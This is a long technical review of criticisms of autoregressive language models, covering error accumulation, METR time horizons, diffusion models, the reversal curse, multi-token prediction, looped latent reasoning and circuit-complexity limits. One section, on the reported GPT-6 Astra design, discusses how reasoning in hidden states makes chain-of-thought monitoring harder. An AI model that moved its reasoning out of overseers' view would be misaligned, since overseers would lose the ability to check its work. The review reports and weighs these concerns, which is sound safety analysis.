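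A model that plans this way needs to learn only which children belong to which parent. With 100 parents who have 50 children each, that is 5,000 facts. In next-token training, the parent is easy to predict once both siblings have appeared, so the model never learns to choose the parent in advance. Instead, it has to learn which pairs of children are siblings, and there are about 250,000 of those.

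Nagarajan and colleagues scored models by the share of their outputs that were valid, different from one another and absent from the training data. For a Gemma model with 2 billion weights, multi-token training raised this score nearly fivefold on two of the tasks. A small diffusion model scored up to five times higher than a next-token model of similar size. They describe the weakness of next-token training on these tasks as inefficient use of data, unlike its complete failure on the path-finding puzzle, and they expect the gap to shrink as the training set grows. In a more realistic test, summarising news articles, the larger multi-token models produced only slightly more varied summaries. The study left out reinforcement learning and chain of thought, both of which the leading models now use.

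### Measurements on long tasks

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, measured how quickly models' errors accumulate on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns a whole number to each of a set of common words. At every turn it gets a word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first addition right almost every time. Without written reasoning, however, even the best model in the main comparison, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake.

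The error rate also rose as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of earlier turns to include a chosen share of wrong totals. The more errors the record contained, the more often the models got the hundredth turn wrong. This happened even in models with more than 200 billion weights, which were nearly perfect on that turn when the record had no errors. The imitation-learning argument predicts this result, which shows that LeCun's assumption of independent errors was too optimistic for these models.

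Models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering did not have this problem. The accuracy of the Qwen3 reasoning models stayed the same even when every earlier total in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught the models to aim for the right answer instead of a likely continuation of the text. Another possible explanation they give is that the models worked out each turn from scratch, since their reasoning never referred back to earlier answers.

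Reasoning also let the models complete far more steps in a single turn. Without it, none of the large models tested could add up more than six numbers at 80% accuracy. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. By LeCun's formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to an error rate of about 0.01% per step. The formula also implies that raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% makes the achievable task ten times as long, so small gains on short tests can understate large gains on long tasks. Adding numbers is an artificial task, though, and doing well at it does not guarantee success at real work.

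METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures how models perform on tasks closer to real work. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that researchers record how long human experts take over each task, estimate how a model's success rate depends on that time, and find the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. METR calls this length the model's time horizon. In February 2026, METR put the horizon of the leading model, Claude Opus 4.6, at 14.5 hours, compared with 4 minutes for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. METR's 2025 study of software tasks had found that horizons were doubling about every seven months.

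These results refute the claim that compounding errors keep left-to-right models from doing long pieces of work. If a model writes 100,000 tokens during a task and succeeds half the time, then by LeCun's formula e can be at most 0.0007%. A defender could reply that e has become very small, but better training and longer reasoning made it small while the models still wrote from left to right. The problem therefore did not need the major redesign that LeCun said it would.

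METR's figures also suggest that the formula is wrong about how success rates fall as tasks get longer. If errors occurred at a constant rate, a model's horizon at 50% success would be about three times its horizon at 80%. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimated 14.5 hours at 50% and 1 hour and 3 minutes at 80%, a ratio of about 14. One likely reason is that tasks of the same length vary a great deal in difficulty. The 14.5-hour estimate is also rough, because the tasks behind the original horizons mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). Even so, a model with a long horizon at 50% may fail often on much shorter tasks.

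### The role of outside checkers

Tools outside the network may explain part of this success. An agent that writes software can run its code, read the error messages and try again. Suppose a model gets each step wrong 1% of the time, but a perfect checker detects every error and the model can make up to three independent attempts. All three attempts fail on only one step in a million, so the model completes a 1,000-step task 99.9% of the time, instead of 0.004% without the checker and retries. If the checker misses one error in ten, about 0.1% of steps still go wrong unnoticed, and the half-life is only about 690 steps. Retrying also helps little if the model has misunderstood the problem and makes the same mistake each time.

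Mathematics has the most reliable checkers. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026), the proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude was written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step.

LeCun can reply that a model with a checker is no longer the kind of system he criticised. In LeCun and Manyika (2026), *Learning Abstractions*, he describes systems that generate many candidate answers and use a second network to choose the best, and he calls them "no longer pure LLMs". The distinction is fair for those systems, but it doesn't cover the reasoning models in Sinha and colleagues' experiments, which stopped being misled by earlier errors without any outside checker. Reinforcement learning needs something to score the answers, but only during training.

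In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found that progress clearly sped up around when reasoning models arrived in 2024, but warned that this may not extend to tasks whose results are harder to verify.

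## What changes when a model predicts many tokens at once?

Critics blame several failures of language models on writing one token at a time. Early mistakes can spoil what follows, models may fail when a task needs a plan before the first word, and facts learned in one order can be hard to recall in the other. Diffusion language models can be used to test this explanation. Most are transformers trained on text by gradient descent, like GPT-style models, but they can fill in several positions at once and in any order. If writing one token at a time were the main cause, these models should largely avoid these failures.

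### How masked diffusion works

In *Large Language Diffusion Models*, Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained the diffusion model LLaDA from scratch on 2.3 trillion tokens. For each training text, they drew a masking rate at random between 0 and 100% and hid each token with that probability. They trained the network to predict the hidden tokens, using the same penalty for each one as in next-token prediction. The network has no causal mask, so it can use the visible text on both sides of a hidden token.

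To write an answer, the model starts with nothing but masks. Suppose a user asks what cows eat and the answer has four tokens. With masks shown as squares and invented confidences, generation might go like this:

| Pass | Text so far | Best guess for each mask | Guesses kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | □ □ □ □ | Cows (95%), eat (50%), eat (45%), grass (80%) | Cows, grass |
| 2 | Cows □ □ grass | mostly (55%), eat (90%) | eat |
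| 3 | Cows □ eat grass | mostly (70%) | mostly |

On every pass, the model predicts all the missing tokens, but the software keeps only the most probable predictions and masks the rest again. If it had kept them all after the first pass, the answer would have been "Cows eat eat grass", because the model's probabilities for each position don't depend on which tokens the software picks for the others in the same pass.

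Suppose a sentence ends in "New York" or "Los Angeles" with equal probability. If the software draws both words at once from their separate probabilities, half the results will be "New Angeles" or "Los York". It can avoid this by drawing one word and leaving the other for the next pass, but then the model is writing one token at a time again.

### Autoregression in random order

A masked diffusion model that fills one position per pass is in effect an autoregressive model that need not go from left to right. Its training loss is also the average loss of an autoregressive model over random token orders. Nie and colleagues give a form of the loss that makes this easy to see. For a text of L tokens, pick a number l at random from 1 to L, mask l randomly chosen tokens, add up the penalties for them and multiply by L/l:

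$$\text{loss} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L}{l}\sum_{i\ \text{masked}} -\log P(x_i \mid \text{visible tokens})\right]$$

Now imagine an autoregressive model that writes the same text in a random order. When l tokens are still missing, the next one is equally likely to be any of them, so the expected penalty for that step is the sum over the missing tokens divided by l. The model takes one such step for each l from 1 to L. Its expected total is therefore L times the average step, which is the formula above. For a text of two tokens, a and b, both calculations give

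$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[-\log P(a) - \log P(b \mid a) - \log P(b) - \log P(a \mid b)\right]$$

The first two terms are the penalty for writing from left to right, and the last two for writing from right to left.

Many developers now leave out the L/l weighting, which changes how much each step counts. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Sahoo, Lemercier and colleagues, 2026) found that this simpler loss makes training about 12% more efficient.

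The chain rule of probability holds for any order, so a perfect predictor would produce the same texts with the same probabilities whatever order it predicted the tokens in. An imperfect predictor makes mistakes, and a standard masked diffusion model cannot change a token it has kept, so a wrong token can cause errors in every later pass. LeCun's error argument depends most on the condition that mistakes cannot be corrected, which also holds for these models.

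Uniform diffusion does allow corrections. It starts from random tokens instead of masks, and the software can replace any of them on a later pass. Google's DiffusionGemma works this way, but it can only replace tokens in the 256-token block it is currently writing.

### Blocks and order

Block diffusion, which uses diffusion only inside each block, is still autoregressive from one block to the next. The probability of a text is again a product, with blocks in place of tokens:

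$$P(\text{text}) = \prod_{k} P(\text{block}_k \mid \text{earlier blocks})$$

With blocks of one token, this is ordinary autoregression. Blocks let the model write texts of any length and reuse its computations for the finished part. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all large diffusion models now use them. Google's developer guide describes DiffusionGemma's method as "block autoregressive". These models therefore break only partly with autoregression.

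Inside a block, the model can fill positions in any order, but this freedom can lower accuracy. Makarov, Xu and Kang (2026), in *Fast at the Frontier, Wrong at the Fallback*, tested four diffusion models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. With wide blocks, the models scored 3 to 46 percentage points higher when the software filled positions from the left than when it filled those the model was most confident about, anywhere in the block. Filling one token per pass instead of several changed accuracy by two points at most. Filling from the left also reduced speed only slightly, because the models became confident about most tokens only when the text before them was nearly complete.

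One cause was that the software often placed the end-of-answer marker too early, leaving too little room for the solution. In one set-up, LLaDA scored 77.7% with blocks of 32 tokens but 13.2% with a single block of 256. Without retraining, banning early end markers raised the lower score to 64.5%, and always filling the leftmost position raised it to 79.3%. Committing to ordinary words too early also lowered accuracy on LLaDA and one other model.

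Writing several tokens at once did little harm on these problems, but abandoning left-to-right order did a lot. Critics often don't distinguish between these two changes. Worked solutions have a natural order, though, and other kinds of text may not. In *Neither Parallel Nor Sequential* (2026), DiffusionGemma showed a moderate tendency to write from left to right, but almost none when it produced structured data.

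### The cost of training

Until recently, the standard estimate was that a diffusion model needs about 16 times as much training computation as an autoregressive model to predict text equally well, as measured by loss. This ratio is the compute multiple. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues revisited the estimate by training about 1,700 models.

| Design and scoring | Compute multiple |
|---|---|
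| Whole-text diffusion, scored over random orders | 17.8 |
| The same models, scored in the order they use at run time | 12.8 |
| Blocks of 32 tokens | 9.6 |
| Blocks of 32, with separate layers for finished and unfinished text | 7.8 |
| Blocks of 8, with separate layers | 4.6 |
| Blocks of 4, with separate layers | 3.0 |

Wang and colleagues tested ten designs that varied in training objective, block size and arrangement of layers. For each design, they trained models of seven to ten sizes at each of five computing budgets, then compared the designs at their best sizes. All the models were transformers in the style of Meta's LLaMA and shared the same training corpus, tokeniser, text length, batch size and learning-rate schedule. Some designs needed more computation per token, so they received less training within the same budget.

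The drop from 17.8 to 12.8 comes entirely from better measurement. The usual score averages over random orders, but a deployed model fills in the tokens it is most confident about first. Wang and colleagues calculated the exact probability a model gives a text under that order. The other reductions come from changes to the models. The multiple falls steadily as the blocks get smaller, so diffusion takes less compute to train as it becomes more like autoregression. Wang and colleagues conclude that some left-to-right bias helps a model learn language.

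This is evidence that diffusion is inefficient, not that it is incapable, and the size of the handicap in practice is uncertain. The multiples are based on training runs of at most 10<sup>20</sup> operations, about a thousandth of what LLaDA needed. Nie and colleagues reported that LLaDA roughly matched their own autoregressive models on six benchmarks when trained with the same amount of computation, although the larger models differed slightly in size. Sahoo and colleagues trained a uniform diffusion model with 1.7 billion weights that predicted text less well than its autoregressive counterpart but scored higher on GSM8K after further training. But Wang and colleagues found that their designs ranked in broadly the same order on eight benchmarks as they did on prediction.

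### When text is scarce

Masked diffusion can overtake autoregression when developers run out of new text and have to repeat what they have. Wang and colleagues cite two studies in which it did so after many passes over the same data. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026) also lists this as an advantage of diffusion, but notes that the original LLaDA remained behind strong autoregressive models such as Qwen2.5.

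Vicentino's experiment with children's stories shows the pattern on a small scale. The models went through the same text about six and a half times. The autoregressive model did best on unseen stories 70% of the way through training and then got worse, a sign that it was memorising its training data. The diffusion model was still improving at the end. But it also had about 32% more weights, and Vicentino did only one training run per model, so the training objective may not explain the whole difference.

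A likely reason is that random masking turns one text into many prediction tasks. A left-to-right model learns ten predictions from a text of ten tokens. A masked model may have to predict any of the ten from any selection of the other nine, which makes 5,120 possible tasks. This variety slows learning at first, but it also lets the model keep learning from repeated text for longer. If good text becomes scarcer than computing power, diffusion may be worth the extra computation it needs for training.

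### DiffusionGemma and Mercury 2

Google released DiffusionGemma in June 2026. Its developers made it by retraining Gemma 4, an autoregressive model with 25 billion weights, of which it uses about 4 billion for any one token. The retraining took less than 10% as many tokens as Gemma 4's own training. Both models have the same transformer backbone, and DiffusionGemma can still write from left to right. Google DeepMind's *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026) gives these scores, all with the models' reasoning mode switched on:

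| Benchmark | DiffusionGemma, diffusion | DiffusionGemma, left to right | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 69.1 | 84.2 | 88.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 73.2 | 79.8 | 82.3 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 69.1 | 71.4 | 77.1 |
| BigBench Extra Hard (reasoning) | 47.6 | 59.1 | 64.8 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.3 | 96.6 | 96.7 |

NVIDIA's model card (2026) compares DiffusionGemma with Gemma 4 on 15 tests. DiffusionGemma scores higher on only one, Humanity's Last Exam without tools (11.0%, against 8.7% for Gemma 4).

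DiffusionGemma writes around 1,480 tokens a second on a single H100 chip, compared with 204 for Gemma 4 in its basic form. It finishes a block of 256 tokens in about 12 passes on average. When a chip generates text for one user one token at a time, it spends most of its time fetching weights from memory. Diffusion lets it do more computation per fetch. A busy server can also do this by processing many users' requests together, so the speed advantage disappears at around 32 simultaneous requests. In the launch post *DiffusionGemma*, O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) recommend the standard Gemma 4 to anyone who needs the best quality.

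The middle column of the table is the most informative because it uses the same weights as the first. On AIME, switching to left-to-right writing recovers 15 of the 19 points that DiffusionGemma lost. If left-to-right writing were the main fault, one would expect the switch to lower the score. The result doesn't show how good diffusion could become, though, because Google DeepMind didn't train the model with diffusion from scratch, and trained it to finish in few passes, which also shortened its answers. In diffusion mode, its answers averaged about 4,000 tokens, against 7,200 for Gemma 4, so it had less room to reason.

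Diffusion does help when an early token depends on later ones in the same block. Google DeepMind asked Gemma 4 and DiffusionGemma to solve 7 × (√(111 + 10) − 3) − 9² and to give the answer before the reasoning, with reasoning mode switched off. Gemma 4 began with −1, worked through the steps and then corrected itself to −25. DiffusionGemma also guessed −1 at first, but it revised the guess while generating the reasoning in the same block, so its finished text began with the right answer. An autoregressive model can get much the same benefit by reasoning before it answers.

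Seeing the whole block at once is not enough by itself to solve Sudoku, where any digit may depend on any other. DiffusionGemma solved none of the test puzzles before special training and 84% afterwards. Measuring how much of that success is due to diffusion would require giving Gemma 4 the same training.

Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model from the start-up Inception Labs, scores higher than DiffusionGemma on most of these tests. In Google DeepMind's measurements, Mercury 2 at its high reasoning setting scored 91.7 on AIME and 79.4 on LiveCodeBench, both better than Gemma 4. It scored below Gemma 4 on GPQA Diamond, with 75.2, and on BigBench Extra Hard, with 48.9. It generated about 600 tokens a second. TWIML AI's *The Race to Production-Grade Diffusion LLMs with Stefano Ermon* (2026), an interview with Inception's chief executive, puts its speed at five to ten times that of small frontier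 models.

Inception has not disclosed Mercury 2's size, so we can't tell from its scores whether diffusion or some other difference is responsible. The scores do show that a model can be good at competition mathematics without writing strictly one token after another. Strict autoregression is therefore not necessary for success at such tasks, and autoregression does not appear to be language models' main weakness at them either.

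### The reversal curse

Diffusion does reduce the reversal curse, in which a model that has learned "A is B" often cannot complete "B is A". For example, it might correctly name a little-known actor's mother but fail to name the actor when asked who her child is. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* that strong models can often work out the reverse when the fact is in the prompt. The difficulty is in recalling it from the weights.

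Nie and colleagues tested this with 496 pairs of lines from Chinese poems. Given one line, the model had to supply either the next line or the previous one. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 82.7% right going forwards and 34.3% going backwards. LLaDA got 48.8% and 42.4%, so it was less accurate overall, but its accuracy depended much less on direction.

The improvement is incomplete, however. *DiffER* (He, Wei and colleagues, 2026) trained LLaDA further on about 1,500 facts of the form "A's parent is B". LLaDA then answered 92% of questions of the form "Who is A's parent?" correctly, but only 47% of "Who is B's child?" and 25% of "Whose parent is B?". It also got only 24% on "Whose child is A?", which has the same answer as "Who is A's parent?", so direction was not the only problem.

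Nor does random masking fully explain why diffusion helps. Masking the first name in "A is B" teaches the model to recover A when B comes later in the sentence. The reversed question requires it to recover A when B comes earlier, which is a different prediction. Jeon and colleagues analysed a transformer with one layer to see how the first skill could carry over to the second. They split the influence of B on the prediction of A into two factors:

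$$\text{influence of } B \text{ on } A = \alpha \times Y_{A,B}$$

Here Y is the strength of the link from B to A stored in the weights, and α is how strongly the masked position attends to B. In transformers that encode the distance between tokens instead of their absolute positions, Y is the same in both directions. Training on one word order strengthens Y, and the model can use it to answer the reversed question as long as α is large enough. They found signs of the same mechanism in LLaDA and Dream, another large diffusion model.

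Fixing the reversal curse therefore depends partly on the transformer's design, not only on giving up next-token prediction. Developers can also address it without diffusion, for example by training an autoregressive model on reversed text. The reversal curse is good evidence that left-to-right training leaves gaps in what a model can recall, but filling those gaps does not require a new class of system.

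### Multi-token prediction

In multi-token prediction, the network still reads from left to right, but its penalty after the first t tokens covers the next k tokens:

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} -\log P_j(x_{t+j} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

With k = 1, this is next-token prediction. A larger k trains the network to predict later words without being given the words in between. This makes it harder for the network to rely on shortcuts like the one Bachmann and Nagarajan found in their path-finding puzzle.

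Gloeckle and colleagues popularised the method for large language models in 2024 with a network that had separate outputs for the next four tokens. Their 13-billion-weight model solved 12% more problems on HumanEval and 17% more on MBPP, two sets of programming tasks, than a comparable next-token model. Smaller models benefited less or got worse. The Chinese company DeepSeek then trained DeepSeek-V3 to predict one extra token, mainly to improve the model itself. After training, its engineers could remove the part that predicted the extra token without affecting ordinary generation.

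They could also keep it to speed up writing, through a technique called speculative decoding. A fast component guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks all the guesses in one pass, which is possible because it computes next-token probabilities at every position in the text it is given. The software keeps the guesses before the first one that the main model rejects, then continues from that point. DeepSeek reported that the guess for the second token was right 85% to 90% of the time. In Google DeepMind's measurements, this kind of speculative decoding raised Gemma 4's speed from 204 to 303 tokens a second.

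Under the standard rule for accepting guesses, speculative decoding produces each possible text with exactly the same probability as the main model would alone. It therefore changes how quickly the text appears but not what the model can write. Multi-token prediction may still address objections to what next-token training teaches, but it does not address objections to left-to-right generation, because the main model still selects each token based on the ones before it.

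## Is a model that reasons in hidden states still a language model?

Some critics argue that thinking should happen in an abstract internal space, and that having to put it into words limits it. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, but it has to put each step into text before building on that step.

In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) give two reasons for thinking it wasteful to reason in words. Most words in a chain of thought only make the text fluent, while a few require hard planning, yet a standard model spends nearly the same computation on every token. They also cite brain-imaging studies in which people's language areas stayed largely inactive during various kinds of reasoning. The second reason is weaker, since a network need not work like a brain.

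In a transformer, the bottleneck is that a result can get from the top layer back to the bottom one only as a written token. Each layer turns a position into a new list of numbers, called its hidden state. The model uses the last hidden state to choose the next token, and only that token becomes the next input. In the model Ouro, described below, a hidden state has 2,048 numbers, or about 33,000 bits if each takes 16, while a token from its vocabulary of 49,152 carries at most 16 bits. Later positions can also use earlier hidden states through attention, but layer 10 has access only to what the first nine layers computed there.

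Latent reasoning, in which a model works through intermediate steps in hidden states, opens another route. There are two main designs.

### Continuous chain of thought

Hao and colleagues call their design Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought". After the question, a marker switches the model into latent mode, where it uses its last hidden state as its next input without choosing a token. After a set number of steps, a second marker switches it back and it writes the answer as usual.

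To train it, Hao and colleagues started with solutions written out in words. They replaced the first step with hidden states, then the first two, and so on until no written steps remained. The training penalty covers only the remaining text, so gradient descent shapes the hidden states by their effect on later tokens. Here are the results for GPT-2 on school mathematics (GSM8K) and on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles about invented categories:

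| What GPT-2 produces before the answer | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Hidden states (Coconut) | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Filler tokens, with Coconut's training schedule | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Nothing, with Coconut's training schedule | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Nothing, with ordinary training | 16.5% | 76.7% |

Hao and colleagues explain the ProsQA result by arguing that a hidden state can keep several options open. In one puzzle, the model at first gave its highest probability, 33%, to a category called "lempus". One step later it gave 87% to a category reachable only through a different option. Written reasoning has to commit to one path at each step. According to *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026), this commitment makes computation precise but risks early missteps.

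As the last three rows of the table show, a model with no hidden steps scored 95.5% on ProsQA after the same training schedule, so the schedule accounts for nearly all of the gain. On GSM8K, hidden states beat filler tokens by ten points, which suggests that they help there, but written reasoning still did better.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, tested this more directly by swapping the hidden states between unrelated questions. They ran four models with 7 or 8 billion weights on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. If the hidden states contained reasoning about the question, swapping them should have ruined the answers. Llama 3's accuracy went from 60.9% to 61.0%, and no model lost more than 3.4 points. When they swapped written reasoning instead, every model lost at least 19 points.

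Zhang and colleagues conclude that the hidden states are placeholders, which seems right for these models on this test. But they had trained the models to reason using simple logic puzzles, and many MMLU questions need recall more than step-by-step work, so the extra steps may have been little help.

### Looped transformers

The second design, the looped transformer, sends each position through the same layers several times before the model writes a token. With L layers and T loops, the effective depth is

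$$\text{effective depth} = L \times T$$

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents Ouro-2.6B, which runs its 48 layers four times. It stores the weights of a 48-layer network but does roughly the computation of a 192-layer one.

Repeating the same operation can be useful because each round starts from a better intermediate result. Newton's method for the square root of 2, for example, replaces a guess x with the average of x and 2/x. Starting from 1, it gives 1.5, then 1.4167, then 1.4142. A looped network learns the operation it repeats. It can still write a chain of thought, but it computes more before writing each word.

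Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, trained a looped model with 3.5 billion weights on 800 billion tokens. The model has two opening layers, four middle layers that loop, and two closing layers, so 32 loops give an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. They varied the number of loops at random during training so that users could choose the number when running the model. When the model wrote out its reasoning on GSM8K, it scored 34.8% with 32 loops and 0% with one loop.

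They also trained a version without loops on 180 billion tokens. It scored 1.8% on GSM8K, while the looped model scored 9.0% at the same point in training. But the looped model did far more computation per token, so the comparison doesn't show that looping is the best use of that computation.

Zhu and colleagues ran a fairer test with small networks that had to solve nested arithmetic problems without writing any steps. On the hardest problems, a network with three layers used once got 11% right, and one that looped its three layers four times got 92%. A network with twelve separate layers, which does as much computation as the looped one, got 35%. Looping did not help networks memorise facts, since they stored about two bits per weight with or without it.

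The full-size results are harder to interpret because the models compared had different training data. Ouro-2.6B scored 90.9% on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, against 62.3% for Qwen3-8B, which has three times as many weights. Among the versions trained to write out their reasoning, Qwen3-8B was ahead on the 2024 AIME competition, with 73.0% against 64.7%. Adding more loops to Ouro also doesn't keep improving its results. Its reasoning version scored 3% on that competition with one loop, 70% with three and 39% with eight.

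Looping seems to give a modest advantage when models are matched for computation, size and memory. Sebastian Raschka, who writes books on building language models, describes one such comparison in his September 2026 review of the research. The study, SMELT, estimated that looped transformers need 7% to 18% less training computation than ordinary ones to predict text equally well.

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026), in *Solve the Loop*, trained a network that refines each prediction until it stops changing. They found that they could remove the loop after training with little loss, because the rest of the network had learned to produce nearly the final result by itself. Part of the loop's benefit may therefore come from its effect on training rather than from extra computation at run time.

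### Latent against written reasoning in 2026

Earlier latent reasoning methods matched written reasoning in school mathematics on small models but fell behind on larger ones. *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers* (Fan, Svete and Lee, 2026) reports that one of the best of these methods matched written reasoning on GPT-2. With a Llama model of 3 billion weights, it scored 62.3% on GSM8K, while written reasoning scored 71.5%.

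Fan and colleagues' own method, LOTUS, scored 70.0% and finished the thinking phase 2.5 times faster. It places 150 hidden positions between the question and the answer and refines them together over six loops. During training, each position also has to predict a particular word or symbol from a written solution. Without that requirement, accuracy fell to 63.3%. LOTUS therefore still learns to reason from text, though it doesn't write out its reasoning at run time. Its hidden states also remain partly readable. When they converted these states into tokens, the top guess matched the written solution 71% of the time.

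Grau García, Padrés Masdemont and colleagues (*From Chain-of-Thought to Loops*, 2026) applied a similar idea to programming, using a model with 1.7 billion weights. Looped latent reasoning averaged 63.6% on four tests, compared with 63.2% for written reasoning, and the reasoning itself was about 42 times faster. But a model trained to answer without reasoning scored 62.7%. Neither kind of reasoning improved scores much on these tests, so the similar results are weak evidence about which is better.

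### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026, the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had built its forthcoming model, GPT-6 Astra, with recurrent depth, another name for looping. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that if this was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date", as Hashim (2026) reports in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*. Developers read models' written reasoning to find out what the models are doing and why, and they have less to read when a model does more of its reasoning in hidden states.

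Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied within hours. In the statement Raschka quotes, he said the depth of computation in OpenAI's current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". He added that the ability to monitor written reasoning is fragile and getting worse, but for reasons that do not depend on changes in architecture.

This statement confirms a limit on depth but not the use of loops, since ordinary layers could also double a network's depth. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, presents the looped design as fact and writes that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said they had limited its use to keep the reasoning legible. Raschka, writing about a week after the first report, thought it highly likely that Astra used loops but noted that OpenAI had not officially confirmed it.

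By a rough calculation, a 48-layer model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning passes through up to 48,000 layers in sequence. If it loops four times and writes only one token, it passes through 192. A model twice as deep as GPT-4 does as many steps in a row for one token as GPT-4 does for two. It can do somewhat more of its reasoning without writing it down, but for a long problem it still has to write down most of the steps. Ouro's reasoning versions loop and also write a chain of thought, although Kahn writes that a looped model's final answer is its only output in natural language.

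OpenAI reported in its documentation for Astra that the model's reasoning was somewhat harder to monitor than its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol's, mostly because it was shorter and less informative. Raschka argues that looping need not be the cause, since a more capable model makes fewer mistakes and backtracks less, so it writes less. Luna, a smaller model in the same family as Sol, needs about 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and he doubts that anyone considers Sol much less interpretable for that reason. He attributes Astra's strong performance, including 99.9% on the puzzle test ARC-AGI-3, mainly to better training methods and data.

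Raschka is right that short reasoning is not evidence of loops. But in a separate note, he says that making a model larger would have the same effect as looping it, because both move computation into hidden states. The worry therefore extends to large models in general. Later research by OpenAI is consistent with this. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that models that predict text better, and models with certain architectural changes, can reason better without written steps. They expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

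Several experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra than about the precedent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Pachocki that other companies might go further even if OpenAI did not. Loops make this easier because a developer can train with a few and try more later, whereas adding ordinary layers means training new weights. Whether more loops would help is uncertain. Geiping and colleagues' model could use many, but Ouro got worse beyond the number it was trained with. According to Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Pachocki had co-written a 2025 paper that asked developers to report on such changes.

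### Which criticisms latent reasoning answers

A looped model such as Ouro is still a language model in the usual sense. It is a transformer that writes from left to right, and it is trained on the next-token loss, averaged over the loops at which it could stop, with a small adjustment to keep it from always using the last one. Coconut departs further, because it predicts no tokens in latent mode, and LOTUS even refines all its hidden steps in parallel. But both still write their answers one token at a time and are trained on text by gradient descent.

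The small looped networks solved nested arithmetic without writing any steps, so transformers can reason through several steps without putting them in words. The bottleneck therefore comes from how developers usually run these models, and is no reason to reject transformers or gradient-trained networks. It may not matter very much either, because in the comparisons between latent and written reasoning, the clearest gain from latent reasoning was in speed, and written reasoning was usually at least as accurate.

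Latent reasoning does not address the objection that models learn only from text. LOTUS depends on written solutions for training, and Ouro learned from web pages, code and mathematics. Looping gives a network more computation on what it has learned but no experience of the world, so it does not provide the world model that LeCun wants.

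## Do the proven limits of transformers apply to all neural networks?

Critics usually argue from what language models have failed to do, but theorists have proved limits on a transformer's expressivity, or what it can compute with the best possible weights. These results come from circuit complexity, which studies how large and deep a circuit has to be to solve a given problem.

### Circuits and transformers

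A circuit in this sense is a set of simple gates wired together without loops. Each gate turns some input bits into one output bit. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest route from input to output. Gates that don't depend on one another can work at the same time, so depth measures how many steps have to happen in sequence. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least a set number of its inputs are 1. With a threshold of three, it outputs 1 for the bits 110011, which contain four ones.

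Each circuit takes inputs of only one length, so theorists study how circuits have to grow with the input length n. Polynomial growth means growth no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n³.

| Class | What solves its problems | Example |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | threshold circuits of polynomial size, with the same depth for every n | multiplying two n-digit numbers |
| NC1 | circuits of two-input gates, with depth that grows like the logarithm of n | combining n rearrangements of five objects |
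| P | ordinary programs that run in polynomial time | working out the output of any given circuit |

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with limited precision that answers in a single pass can compute only functions in the complexity class TC0. TC0 lies inside NC1, which lies inside P. The intuition behind the result is that each layer does only a few steps of arithmetic in sequence. A longer text gives each layer more positions to process, but the layer processes them in parallel, so the equivalent circuit gets wider without getting deeper.

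The theorem allows each number inside the network roughly log n bits, enough to give every position in the text its own number. *Transformers in Uniform TC0* (2024) extends the bound to precision far higher than is practical.

If TC0 is smaller than the classes above it, such a transformer cannot perfectly solve many familiar problems, including planning and deciding whether a logical formula can be true. Merrill and Sabharwal say these limits apply only to exact answers on sufficiently long inputs. The theorem also doesn't cover a model that reads its own earlier output, as every model does when it writes a chain of thought.

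### An assumption that nobody has proved

The theorem rules out solving an NC1 problem only if that problem lies outside TC0, and nobody has proved that any NC1 problem does. Most complexity theorists believe that some do. But *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a survey from August, lists even whether TC0 equals P, which contains NC1, as an open question.

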